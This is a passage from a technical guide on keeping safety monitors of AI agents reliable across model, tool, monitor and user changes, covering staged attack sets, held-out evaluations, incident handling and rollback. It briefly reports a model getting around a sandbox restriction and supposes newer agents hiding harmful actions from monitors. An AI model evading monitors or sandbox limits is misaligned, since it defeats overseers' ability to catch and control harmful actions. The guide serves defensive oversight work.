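When developers know about a change in advance, they can recalibrate the monitor before it takes effect instead of waiting for the error rates to change. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends this for industrial detectors whenever engineers change the process settings. For unexpected changes, it recommends that the detector stop making decisions until it has learned the new conditions. Pausing an agent's monitor in this way would remove the protection when the developer knows least about the risks. Restricting the agent's permissions during that time would be safer.

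| Change | What it can alter | What to do before release |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | Harmless actions and the way harm looks | Replay recorded tasks and have the new model carry out the staged attacks again |
| New tool or wider permissions | New kinds of harmless action and new kinds of harm | Write attacks that use the tool, and run the monitor on its actions in shadow mode |
| New monitor model or prompt | The score of every trace | Rescore stored traces and attacks, then compute a new threshold |
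| New group of users | Harmless actions | Measure the false positive rate on a sample of their traffic |
| New definition of forbidden behaviour | The labels | Relabel the stored traces before using them again |

Switching to a new agent model takes the most work, because stored attack traces show only how the old model behaved. A monitor's miss rate on those traces stays the same even if the new agent hides its actions better. OpenAI's long-running model found a way around a sandbox restriction that had made earlier models give up, so a miss rate measured on an older agent may be too low for its successor.

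If the monitor is a language model that another company hosts, that company may update it without the developer noticing. To detect such changes, the developer can score the same few hundred stored traces every day and check whether the results change. The scores may vary a little from run to run, so the developer first has to measure that variation.

### Fixed attacks, held-out attacks and real incidents

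The team needs a fixed set of attacks to compare results over time. Totals alone can hide important differences. Suppose the old monitor missed 50 of 500 attacks and the new one misses 45. The new monitor might have caught 40 that the old one missed and missed 35 that the old one caught. A net gain of five could easily be due to chance, and the 35 new misses may include an attack that the team must catch.

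Developers will gradually tune the monitor to the fixed set, so they also need attacks they haven't seen, like the second set Apollo Research kept from Anthropic. A held-out set loses its value with use, because a team that tries ten prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out attacks has tuned the monitor to them too. Someone outside the team can hold the set, report only the totals, and replace some of the attacks after each release.

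The same approach works for the labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "golden set" of expert-labelled content, which the company uses to compare language models, improve their prompts and manage policy changes. Pinterest starts using a model's labels to measure a type of violation only after Dobi and colleagues have checked that they match the majority verdict of three people to within a set tolerance.

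Real incidents belong in the test sets because they are the best available examples of harm, but the team should report results on them separately. Suppose a monitor misses 10 of 100 staged attacks, and the team adds ten real incidents that it found because the monitor missed them. The miss rate on the combined set rises from 10% to 18%, although the monitor hasn't changed. After developers fix the monitor, it may catch all ten, but this shows only that those particular failures won't recur. The team can get better evidence about how the monitor will handle the next incident by holding out some incidents before anyone uses them to improve it.

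### Rolling back

If a new version performs badly, the team should be able to restore the previous one in a single step. A threshold works only with the monitor it was computed for, so the team has to store the two together, along with the prompt and the list of tools the agent had. Suppose the old monitor used a threshold of 7 and the new one, whose scores run lower, uses 4. Restoring the old monitor but leaving the threshold at 4 would flood reviewers with false alarms. If an engineer restored only the threshold, the new monitor would flag almost nothing, and the team might take the lack of flags as a sign that the rollback worked.

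Rolling back the monitor doesn't help if the agent has changed. The old monitor's error rates are known only for the old agent, so the team has to either restore both or test the old monitor on the new agent first. Running the old monitor in shadow mode for the first few weeks after a release makes that test easier, because it shows how the monitor would have scored the new agent's actions. The team should also keep the old agent available until that test is done. If it can't, the remaining option is to withdraw the permissions that the monitor was supposed to make safe.
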